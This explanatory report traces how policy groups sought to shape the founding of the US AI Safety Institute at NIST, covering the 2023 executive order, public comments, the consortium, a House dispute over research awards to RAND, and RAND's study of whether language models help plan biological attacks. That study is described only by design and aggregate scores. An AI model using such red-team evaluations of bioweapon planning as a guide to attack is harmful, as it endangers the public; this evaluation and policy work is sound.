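# Think tanks and the founding of the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, 2023 to 2024

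## How was the US AI Safety Institute created, and where could policy groups influence it?

The US AI Safety Institute was a federal office for testing advanced AI models and writing guidance on their safety. The Department of Commerce announced it on 1 November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science and voluntary standards. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

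AI companies had an interest in what the institute would do, as did policy groups: think tanks, research institutes and advocacy organisations that try to inform or change policy. Some of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many of the movement's funders and members prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. What any of these groups could change depended on what kind of agency NIST is and how the institute was created.

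### Why NIST

NIST has no power to regulate AI, so it cannot license a model or stop a company from releasing one. The institute secured access to unreleased models in August 2024 by signing agreements with two willing developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

NIST is a measurement agency. Its Face Recognition Vendor Test evaluates companies' face recognition software, and AI researchers know the agency through MNIST, a handwriting dataset built from NIST's databases that helped drive progress in computer vision in the 1990s. Congress gave NIST a broader job in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which mandated a framework for managing AI risk, according to the House Science Committee's *Lucas Congratulates NIST on Launch of AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). In January 2023,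 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of approaches for assessing and managing the risks of AI systems in any industry.

By the time the institute was created, the framework had given NIST a process for developing AI guidance and an audience for it. Before drafting guidance, the agency usually issues a request for information (RFI), a public notice inviting anyone to comment in writing. It then holds workshops and listening sessions. Policy groups worried about extreme risks were already taking part in this process. The speaker list for an October 2022 workshop on the framework (NIST, 2022) puts Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, on a panel with Tony Barrett of UC Berkeley. The reading for that panel included a paper on standards for catastrophic AI risks. After launching the framework, NIST opened a resource centre in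 March 2023 and a public working group on generative AI in June, according to Tabassi's (2023) slides, *A USAISI Workshop*.

The framework also had support in both parties, which was rare for an AI policy. Shortly before its release, two Republican committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, in effect defended it when they complained to the White House that the administration's "AI Bill of Rights" ran counter to it (Inside Cybersecurity, *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts*).

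Choosing NIST was also legally convenient. A president can give an existing agency new work by executive order, but a new power to regulate AI would have required an act of Congress, and in 2023 Congress had not agreed on one. The choice has outlasted the administration that made it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that again routes AI benchmarking through NIST's director and again relies on a voluntary framework for developers, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

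### What outsiders had asked for

The most detailed public proposal to fund AI evaluation at NIST in the months before the order came from the AI developer Anthropic. In April 2023 it published *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), which called more money for NIST a "shovel ready" idea compared with proposals for a new regulator or a pause in AI development. The memo behind it, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), proposed adding $15 million and 22 positions to the 2023 level, which would have doubled the staff on NIST's AI programmes. NIST had requested an increase of only $5 million. By Anthropic's count, Congress had last met a NIST request for AI funding in full in the 2020 budget round.

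Anthropic wanted the money to fund, among other things, a voluntary testbed for language models, modeled on the face recognition test, where developers could catch risks before release. The company presented this as a complement to regulation, and it was the mildest option then under discussion. "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild," co-founder Jack Clark said, as quoted in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*.

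Anthropic addressed the memo to the subcommittees that write NIST's appropriation, the law that funds an agency for a year. One of the 2024 spending bills contained $15 million for NIST's work on AI standards, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*. Anthropic had asked for a $15 million increase over the previous year, but the bill's $15 million may not have been an increase, so the match is weak evidence that the memo had any effect.

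Think tanks had their turn on 22 June 2023, when the House Science Committee heard five witnesses. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation, made the one direct request on NIST's behalf. The official record, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has him asking Congress to give the agency the resources to keep applying its framework and to take full part in international standards work. That was the fourth of his five recommendations. The others included:

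- research into general methods for evaluating AI systems before deployment;
- risk assessments before companies train very large models, and red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm) before they deploy them;
- compulsory reports on very large computing clusters, training runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations".

Lucas, who chaired the hearing, asked whether regulating AI one use at a time would be enough. Matheny answered that testing was essential because, with large general-purpose models, "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). If he was right, someone had to be able to run the tests, whatever Congress later decided about regulation.

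In his opening statement, Dewey Murdick, who led Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked for incident reporting, outside auditors and more red-teaming, but he made no requests of NIST. He thought that a licensing system, if Congress chose one, might need a new agency. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher at Harvard, came closest to describing the future institute. She recommended a "non-regulatory technology body" to support existing regulators, modelled on British and European centres. None of the five witnesses proposed an AI safety institute at NIST in their opening statements.

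### What the order says about an institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days (until late July 2024) to produce a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, and guidelines for red-teaming. By the same deadline, NIST had to start an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, focusing on those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

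The order does not mention an AI Safety Institute. It explicitly provides for other new bodies, setting up a White House AI Council and directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish an AI Safety and Security Board, but it gives NIST only tasks.

Members of Congress nonetheless traced the institute to the order. Six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST in December 2023 on the understanding that the order had directed the agency to establish it, and a press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), describes the institute as "established in" the order. This is a mistake, because the order's text does not ask for an institute, though Biden may well have asked for one elsewhere. The executive branch was more careful. The Commerce Department announced the institute "at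 the direction of President Biden" and said it would support the responsibilities that the order had assigned, while NIST later said the institute was created "following" the order.

The executive branch created the institute without a statute, so a later administration could rename or redirect it without a vote in Congress. The institute also came with no money, since section 13 made the whole executive order subject to available appropriations.

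However, the order gave NIST's voluntary documents more force than the word "voluntary" suggests. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, including the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until the department set its own threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Section 4.3 directed Homeland Security to incorporate the framework into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and other agencies to then take steps towards making all or part of those guidelines compulsory. Section 10.1 drew on the framework for minimum practices in the government's own use of AI. Wording that an outside group got into a NIST guideline could therefore later become part of a binding rule.

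Matheny had given Congress the same figure, 10^26, four months earlier. RAND reportedly helped draft the order, but the shared figure alone does not show who took it from whom.

### From announcement to leadership

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on 1 November at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reports that she told academics and company representatives there she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to join a consortium. The department's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), also listed civil society as a partner.

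NIST issued the formal invitation on 2 November in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). Any organisation could send a letter of interest describing what it would contribute, and NIST would choose among complete letters, first come, first served. Those it accepted would sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract under which outside organisations work with a federal laboratory. The notice lists seventeen areas of useful expertise. Most are technical, but the list also includes AI governance and economic analysis, so a think tank without its own models or computing power could still qualify.

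On 17 November NIST held a half-day public session for prospective consortium members, in the Commerce Department's auditorium and online. *A USAISI Workshop* (2023) gives the purpose as learning how NIST and "the community" could work together. One policy group, the Center for Democracy & Technology, was represented on the panel by Miranda Bogen, who spoke alongside the head of the Allen Institute for AI and a dean from Carnegie Mellon University. After the panel, the agenda scheduled two 45-minute discussions, one of them for feedback on the consortium's working groups.

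According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, NIST created five such groups based on the workshop: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. All five correspond to work the order had already assigned to NIST or the Commerce Department, so the workshop's attendees cannot have changed the agenda much.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's leaders on 7 February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, had worked on economic policy at the White House. She had been "a driving force" behind the domestic parts of the AI executive order, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led development of the AI Risk Management Framework at NIST. The next day, Raimondo announced the institute's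 consortium, with more than 200 members.

### Five routes of influence

Written comments were the easiest way for policy groups to influence NIST. Anyone could answer a request for information, and a good comment could change what a guideline covered or how it defined a risk. But NIST could ignore the advice, and no comment could change the tasks and deadlines in the executive order.

Consortium members had regular contact with NIST staff through work that included developing guidelines, benchmarks and test methods. In return, they contributed expertise, data or facilities. A CRADA does not allow NIST to pay its partners, and NIST warned applicants that it might not use what they offered.

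Research awards would have moved money in the other direction, from the institute to outside organisations. Foushee's office reported that the institute would make these extramural awards for research on AI safety. The six committee leaders complained of "significant disagreement" in the field over scope, taxonomies and definitions, and whoever builds the first accepted tests helps to settle the definitions. An award would not have given its holder any say over what NIST published, and it depended on the institute having money to give.

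The institute's leaders would decide which risks to test for first, so policy groups could influence its priorities by recommending candidates or having their own staff hired. But Raimondo chose the director and chief technology officer, and she filled both posts from inside the government. Appointees also had no power to compel a company to hand over a model.

The remaining way to influence the institute was through Congress, which controlled its funding. NIST was short of money well before the institute existed. Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support Its Role* cites a 2023 National Academies study, which found that 63 percent of the research buildings on NIST's two campuses failed the Commerce Department's own standard for acceptable condition. Groups could lobby for an appropriation, such as the extra $10 million that six House members sought for the institute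 in February 2024, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). An appropriation would pay for staff and equipment for a year but would not change the institute's legal position. Groups could also press for an authorization, a law that gives a body a legal basis and sets the sums Congress may later provide. A House bill described in Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* would have provided a legal basis by writing an AI centre into the 2020 act. That would have made the institute's work harder for a later administration to abandon, but Congress would still have had to approve the money every year.

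## What did policy groups tell NIST, and what did joining its consortium involve?

On 21 December 2023, seven weeks after President Biden signed the executive order, NIST (2023) published a request for information on how to carry it out. Anyone could submit up to 25 pages by 2 February 2024. NIST would make every response public and would not accept comments submitted with a request to keep part of them confidential. It preferred "specific and actionable" information to general statements about the challenges.

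### What NIST asked

Besides asking what its generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework should contain, NIST wanted advice on four subjects:

- **Evaluation:** how to design test environments and measure what AI systems can do. NIST named several risks it wanted to measure, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help for cyber attackers, bias, and effects on equity and human rights.
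- **Red-teaming:** where it works best, what it misses, who should be on the team, whether small organisations can afford it, and whether to test the model alone or the whole system around it.
- **Synthetic content:** how to label, detect and trace the origin of AI-generated material, how easily people can defeat those techniques, and how to stop models from producing child sexual abuse material.
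- **International standards:** which AI systems most need common standards, how to get them adopted, and what they would do to competition and trade.

NIST ranked neither weapons risks nor equity above the other, so groups with very different concerns about AI could answer the same questions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for 60 more days to respond, partly because NIST had published the request over the holidays. NIST refused. In its response, *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments*, the Chamber complained that companies could give only "limited feedback," which might make the rules worse. But the order's deadlines left NIST little time to spare. An extension would have run into April 2024, when, according to slides from NIST (2024), the agency was already releasing drafts for public comment.

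### Who answered

NIST's published list of responses has 242 entries. About 70 are from companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 20 are from trade associations. Another 69 carry an individual's name and 13 are anonymous. Roughly 35 are from think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups, though the number depends on how groups are classified. Most of the rest are from universities, technical bodies and governments, including a joint response from 20 states. Despite the Chamber's complaint, companies and trade associations submitted more than twice as many responses as policy groups.

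The policy groups had different priorities. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute work on catastrophic risks, the Electronic Privacy Information Center on privacy, and Access Now on digital rights. The Center for Data Innovation generally favours light regulation.

### What the policy groups wanted

The most detailed advice on extreme risks came from three staff members of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. NIST filed their response under GovAI's name, although the three wrote that the views were their own. *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments under the Executive Order* (Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung, 2024) covers only "dual-use foundation models". Executive Order 14110 defines these as large models, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that are very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks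 that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and carrying out powerful cyberattacks. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

Schuett and colleagues wanted NIST to recommend that developers of these models publish a safety policy, test for dangerous capabilities throughout development, let outsiders examine the models, monitor them after release and report incidents to the authorities. They also proposed a way to decide whether to release a model, which combined two tests:

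1. The developer commits in advance to a rule, such as not releasing a model that gets a certain result in an evaluation unless certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies with rules of this kind.
2. The developer estimates how much risk the release would add and compares the estimate with a limit set beforehand. The example in the response was a limit of 0.1% on any increase in the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil.

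The proposal included the second test because a developer can follow a rule perfectly without knowing whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One model was nuclear power, where plant operators follow detailed rules and must also keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below one in 100,000 per year. Schuett and colleagues conceded that methods for estimating AI risks were still under development. This is a serious weakness, since a limit of 0.1% means little if reasonable estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

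The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) focused more on learning from failures. It thought the United States would need several systems for reporting AI incidents, because each has a different flaw. Compulsory reports are consistent but costly to produce, voluntary ones may omit what companies would rather hide, and reports from the public reveal new harms early but vary in quality. CSET also wanted officials to record how many people an error affected as well as how badly, so that a small harm to a large population would not be overlooked.

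CSET also suggested that NIST run an online portal where companies could report technical advances, which would help it update the framework faster, and support testbeds where companies could try out voluntary standards. It proposed an international body for AI modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly names countries with weak controls on money laundering. The AI body would also name companies. NIST could not have created such a body, so this proposal was in effect advice to the rest of the government.

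Data & Society's *Response to Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST’s Assignments* (2024) began with a recent letter to NIST from the House Science Committee, which the research institute cited for the point that AI safety methods were contested and lacked scientific validity. Data & Society concluded that NIST should build agreement on methods that protect people's rights, and that civil society and "historically impacted communities" should take part. It advised NIST to:

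- keep the framework's attention on how people and institutions use AI, as well as on the technology;
- use existing tools, such as human rights impact assessments and standard documents describing a model's training and intended uses;
- write model terms for relations between auditors and developers, since NIST could not itself demand access to a company's system;
- check whether models work equally well in all the languages they support.

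Data & Society was wary of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. A benchmark can show that one system outperforms another without showing that either is suitable for a particular job, and harm arises when systems are put to use. Data & Society added that the data behind NIST's own face recognition test had included mugshots of minors accused of crimes, which complicated the case for treating that test as a model for AI evaluation, as Anthropic did.

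The American Action Forum, a market-minded think tank, wanted NIST to take on less new work. In its *Comments for the Record* (2024), it called NIST an "ideal candidate" to write guidelines, but asked for flexibility. In *Federal AI Action*, the group said it wanted NIST to build on techniques that industry was already developing to label AI-generated content. It also wanted NIST to hold off on definitive guidance about synthetic content while courts and Congress dealt with copyright and deepfakes. The group warned against aligning American standards with European or Chinese rules that might slow AI development.

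These groups meant different things by red-teaming. CSET wanted it to cover both safety and security, and to include attacks on the whole system as well as prompts meant to make a model misbehave. The American Action Forum wanted to reserve the term for problems of security, privacy and intellectual property, and to call the rest "AI testing". Schuett and colleagues wanted it to focus on dangerous capabilities, because they thought it found those better than benchmarks did. Data & Society thought it worked best on well-defined flaws and should be only one part of a wider assessment. A narrower definition could have left developers with less to report under the executive order.

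The groups agreed more on letting outsiders test models. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked that outside evaluators have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. Schuett and colleagues asked for much the same. CSET wanted an independent organisation to design and run some of the tests on foundation models, and Data & Society wanted external groups to have access during red-teaming.

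Other groups pressed their own priorities in response to the request. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) asked for more guidance on transparency, accountability and controls on data. The Future of Life Institute's *Response to Request for Information* (2024) covered military uses, "open" models and minimum criteria for deciding that a risk is unacceptable.

### Did the comments change the guidance?

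The institute's draft guidance on misuse is a good place to look for the policy groups' influence. NIST released the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. According to NIST, it gives guidelines for managing the risks these models pose to security, the economy and public health or safety.

In February, Schuett and colleagues at GovAI recommended that developers continuously monitor released models for signs of misuse. The government's July draft guidance included a very similar recommendation. The GETTING-Plurality Research Network, a group at Harvard, singled out the draft's Objectives 5 and 6 for praise because they covered both safety before release and monitoring afterwards.

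NIST could have got the idea from several places other than GovAI's response, and the July draft might well have looked the same on this point without it. GovAI itself had urged NIST to draw on a British government paper about safety practices for advanced AI, published before the November 2023 summit. NIST had already mentioned monitoring in its request for information. Data & Society, whose priorities were very different from GovAI's, had also asked for "continuous evaluation" with feedback from users and affected communities.

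GovAI's proposal for numerical limits on the added chance of a biological attack is a better test of influence, because few other groups are likely to have suggested it. A similar limit in the draft would have been fairly good evidence that GovAI had influenced it. The draft does not seem to have contained such a limit, although it does seem to have included advice that GovAI's researchers shared with other groups. After reading the draft, researchers at RAND, which had also answered the original request, told the institute in *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* that developers needed more specific recommendations on risk thresholds, threat profiles and bounty programmes, which reward people for finding flaws.

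The draft drew a new round of comments. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) supported the draft overall and called its recommendations "useful and actionable". Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, objected that the draft treated very different models alike. They suggested looking at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it, so that the guidance could distinguish openly available models from more tightly controlled ones.

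The institute later issued a second draft, and the Center for AI Policy proposed five changes to it. NIST finished its guidance on other subjects faster. It released drafts on generative AI, secure software, synthetic content and global standards in April 2024 and had published final versions of all four by late November, according to NIST (2025).

### Joining the consortium

Anyone could send a comment, but NIST chose who joined the consortium. Applicants had to describe their intended role, their expertise and the products, services or data they would use in a letter of interest, according to a call that the American Economic Association reposted. NIST (2023) was also looking for members who could provide space or host researchers, workshops and conferences.

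The call gave 2 December 2023 as the date for letters, although NIST stated in its formal notice that it would accept them on an ongoing basis. Crouse (2024) reports in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* that applications stayed open until 15 January and that NIST chose about 200 members from more than 600 interested organisations. NIST could make a different agreement with organisations that were legally barred from signing a CRADA.

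NIST did not pay members, but policy groups presented membership as a chance to shape policy. Dan Correa, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, said in its announcement, "We're proud to help shape frameworks" (FAS, 2024). The Center for a New American Security said it looked forward to "actively participating" (CNAS, 2024). Both statements date from the day Raimondo announced the consortium, so they show only what the groups hoped to achieve.

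The policy groups on NIST's inaugural list of consortium members include RAND and CNAS, which have long worked on national security, and the Institute for Progress, which works on innovation policy. The list also includes the Center for AI Safety and METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, as well as EPIC, Data & Society and the National Fair Housing Alliance. But most members were not policy groups. They included seven banks, the oil company BP, the tractor maker Deere and the New York Public Library. With so many members, being listed is little evidence of how much any one of them mattered.

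Some groups both commented to NIST and joined its consortium. The Center for Democracy & Technology mentioned in its comment (CDT, 2024) that it was already a consortium member as of January, before the public announcement. RAND, CSET, GovAI, Data & Society, EPIC and the Federation of American Scientists also did both.

The Future of Life Institute commented but is not on the inaugural list, which Crouse called "an interesting omission". The list names only members, so it does not show whether the institute never applied, applied too late or was refused. IAPS and the Center for AI Policy also commented but are not on the list. CNAS, the Institute for Progress and METR are members but do not appear among the commenters.

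### What the consortium produced, and its new name

When the consortium began, NIST said that members would contribute to guidelines on the five subjects its working groups covered. NIST published guidance on several of these subjects in 2024, but it is hard to tell how much members contributed. The first drafts came out in April, less than three months after the announcement, so members had little time to influence them. They had longer to influence the final versions, but so did everyone else who commented on the drafts.

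NIST does not appear to have published a list of the consortium's own work. When it announced changes to the consortium in May 2026, NIST said the group had brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards, but it named no publication, benchmark or dataset that they had produced. Members may have done useful work that appeared under NIST's name, but there is little public record of what more than two years of membership produced.

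The announcement, on 29 May 2026, renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its scope to include AI innovation and adoption. One of its new aims is to promote the use of AI technology developed in the United States. Six task groups now do the work:

- one writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards on AI testing that NIST will pass to private standards bodies;
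- one develops tools for assessing AI's risks and effects, for use in ARIA, a NIST evaluation programme;
- one looks for gaps in the science of AI evaluation;
- one works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation, faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information;
- one produces templates for documenting datasets, models and tests;
- one shares methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks, restarting a group from the old consortium.

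FedScoop described the change as part of a "trend away from safety" and traced it to a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That description fits the name and the stated aims, but it fits the task groups less well, since several of them still deal with risks and one continues the earlier work on chemical and biological security.

The new consortium is still open to policy groups. As in 2023, NIST invites organisations with relevant technical capabilities, and letters of interest have no deadline. NIST says everyone who takes part on an organisation's behalf must be named in its CRADA. Existing members do not have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the changes. A group that joined in 2024 to work on AI safety must therefore accept the consortium's new goals to stay.

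## Why did House lawmakers object to NIST's planned research awards, and what was RAND's part?

NIST did not pay the members of its consortium, but in late 2023 it was planning to fund AI safety research by outside groups. On 14 December, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to object to how it was doing this. Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren led their parties on the full committee, while Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Valerie Foushee led theirs on two subcommittees.

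### What the lawmakers objected to

The lawmakers applauded NIST's "important efforts" on trustworthy AI, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*. Their first complaint was that NIST had announced no competition for the awards.

Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for Lucas, said in Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) that NIST staff told committee staff on 2 November that the agency planned to fund two outside groups. This was the day after the Commerce Department announced the institute, and there had been no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at its public session on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. The lawmakers sent their letter three days later.

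NIST may have skipped a grant competition because one can take months and the executive order's deadlines were tight. Federal agencies sometimes do this, and the Department of Homeland Security had given RAND a contract without competition in June 2022, for research on misinformation. But without a public notice, no other group could apply for NIST's money or ask why the agency had picked those two.

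The lawmakers' second objection was to the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not faced enough expert criticism, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee. They also accused outside groups of hiding "behind secrecy" and failing to provide evidence. They thought good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop, and that NIST should not rush. They expected the agency to hold award winners to the same standards as other federally funded researchers, and asked for a briefing on how it would choose recipients and spend the money.

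Rumman Chowdhury, who had testified to the committee in June, welcomed the letter. She told Politico that Congress was starting to see "how much measurement matters" in deciding how to regulate AI.

The signers did not oppose the institute itself. Two months later, Stevens and Obernolte led the request for an extra $10 million for it. In June 2026 the committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to establish the institute's successor in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

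### Was RAND one of the two groups?

The lawmakers did not name either group in their letter. They mentioned RAND only in a footnote, citing its report on AI and biological attacks as an example of work without academic peer review.

Politico reported that NIST planned to fund RAND, citing two anonymous people with knowledge of the situation, an AI researcher and an AI policy professional at a major technology company. Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny the claim, and she would not name the other group. Lofgren's spokesperson declined to comment, RAND did not respond, and NIST would not say whether it had mentioned RAND to committee staff.

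The footnote is consistent with the claim but is weak evidence for it, because biological attacks are among the most discussed dangers of AI and lawmakers looking for an example of unreviewed research might have chosen RAND's report anyway. The policy professional was also openly critical of RAND and worked in an industry whose products the institute was going to test. Politico still wrote of RAND's "nascent partnership" with NIST as though it were settled. NIST likely had RAND in mind, but no document or named official has confirmed it.

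NIST publicly answered that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no determinations. It also promised to work openly and said it maintained its scientific independence. This does not contradict Vaughan, since an agency can intend to fund two groups in early November and still have made no formal decision by mid-December. NIST may also have changed its plans after the committee complained.

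### Why RAND drew suspicion

RAND had already helped with the executive order. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that Matheny had acknowledged this help days before Biden signed the order. How much RAND contributed is in dispute. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. RAND's spokesperson had said it provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

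Section 4 contains most of NIST's safety tasks. If both Politico reports are right, RAND helped write a set of government tasks and then stood to receive money to help carry them out. That would have been a good reason to hold an open competition, even if RAND was the best candidate.

Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. This overlap does not prove that RAND drafted any of the order, because the White House could have taken the ideas from his public testimony. Cruz's letter is openly partisan. He presented the order as a plan to control speech, and his conclusions deserve more caution than the documents he cited.

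The second source of suspicion was money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and that supports many effective altruist causes. It gave RAND two gifts for work on technology policy in 2023:

- $5.5 million, apparently in April, for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy;
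- $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order, for the same purposes as well as RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023).

The total of $16 million matches Cruz's figure and is consistent with Politico's "over $15 million". Neither record mentions NIST or the executive order. Both gifts were for Matheny to spend at his discretion, which let RAND choose the projects but also made the foundation's confidence in him important. Open Philanthropy separately gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity on the same terms. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists another $2.5 million in May 2025, after the dispute.

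Politico also counted both Matheny and Alstott as effective altruists. Matheny was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He then worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. In September 2023 Anthropic listed him as one of five members of the trust that oversees the company. Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round.

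Many AI and biosecurity researchers who were critical of these ties told Politico that effective altruists gave too much weight to catastrophic risks with little evidence behind them. They also suspected the movement of helping leading AI companies, either by burdening competitors or by distracting regulators from harms that AI was already causing. Cruz went further and wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, not from Anthropic or OpenAI.

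Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner pointed out, so shared funders and friends do not show that anyone took instructions. Such support can still give a few wealthy donors a great deal of influence over which experts the government hears from.

RAND does not seem to have publicly answered the charge that its funding compromised its independence in this case. Its reports include a general statement that it requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest, names the funders of its published research and has policies to protect intellectual independence. These safeguards are reasonable, but they cover conflicts inside RAND and do not address the lawmakers' complaint about how NIST chose whom to fund.

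### Did the lawmakers get the science right?

The lawmakers made a mistake of their own when they criticised the field's evidence. One of their examples was a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. The lawmakers wrote that other researchers had "debunked" this claim, and cited Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

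That paper is instead about "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors are independent, its score is *p*⁵. When *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score jumps from about 3% to 59%. If researchers count wrong digits, the same improvement appears as a smooth fall in the average from 2.5 to 0.5.

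The paper supports this with several tests. Changing the scoring method made the sudden jumps disappear for GPT-3 models doing arithmetic and for Google's LaMDA models on other tasks. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, more than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier researcher had identified appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

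Schaeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4, and the conference version of their paper does not cite the Microsoft study. The Microsoft claim was about how capable one model had become, not whether its abilities had arrived suddenly. A model can improve smoothly and still end up very capable. Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

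The paper supports the lawmakers' general point that poor measurement can produce impressive but misleading results. It also raises a concern about secrecy similar to theirs, that scientific progress can suffer when companies do not let outsiders study their models. Even so, the lawmakers were careless to write "debunked" when they were asking others for more rigour. They also cited the May 2023 preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, although NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper that year.

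### How good was RAND's study?

The lawmakers had a stronger case against RAND's report on biological attacks, at least as it stood when they wrote. The 2023 version described the method and some early observations. Language models had produced text that could help someone plan an attack, but RAND called the study preliminary in its newsletter and acknowledged that it "remains to be seen" whether the models added to what people could already find online, which was what policymakers most needed to know.

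RAND published the comparison in January 2024, the month after the letter, as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In the experiment, 12 main teams of three researchers each played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work for up to 80 hours.

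Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated each plan's biological and operational feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their disagreements and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings using a geometric mean, so a plan needed to do well on both.

| Teams | Number | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
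| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with a language model scored 0.22 points lower than those without one. The difference was not statistically significant. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans counted as satisfactory.

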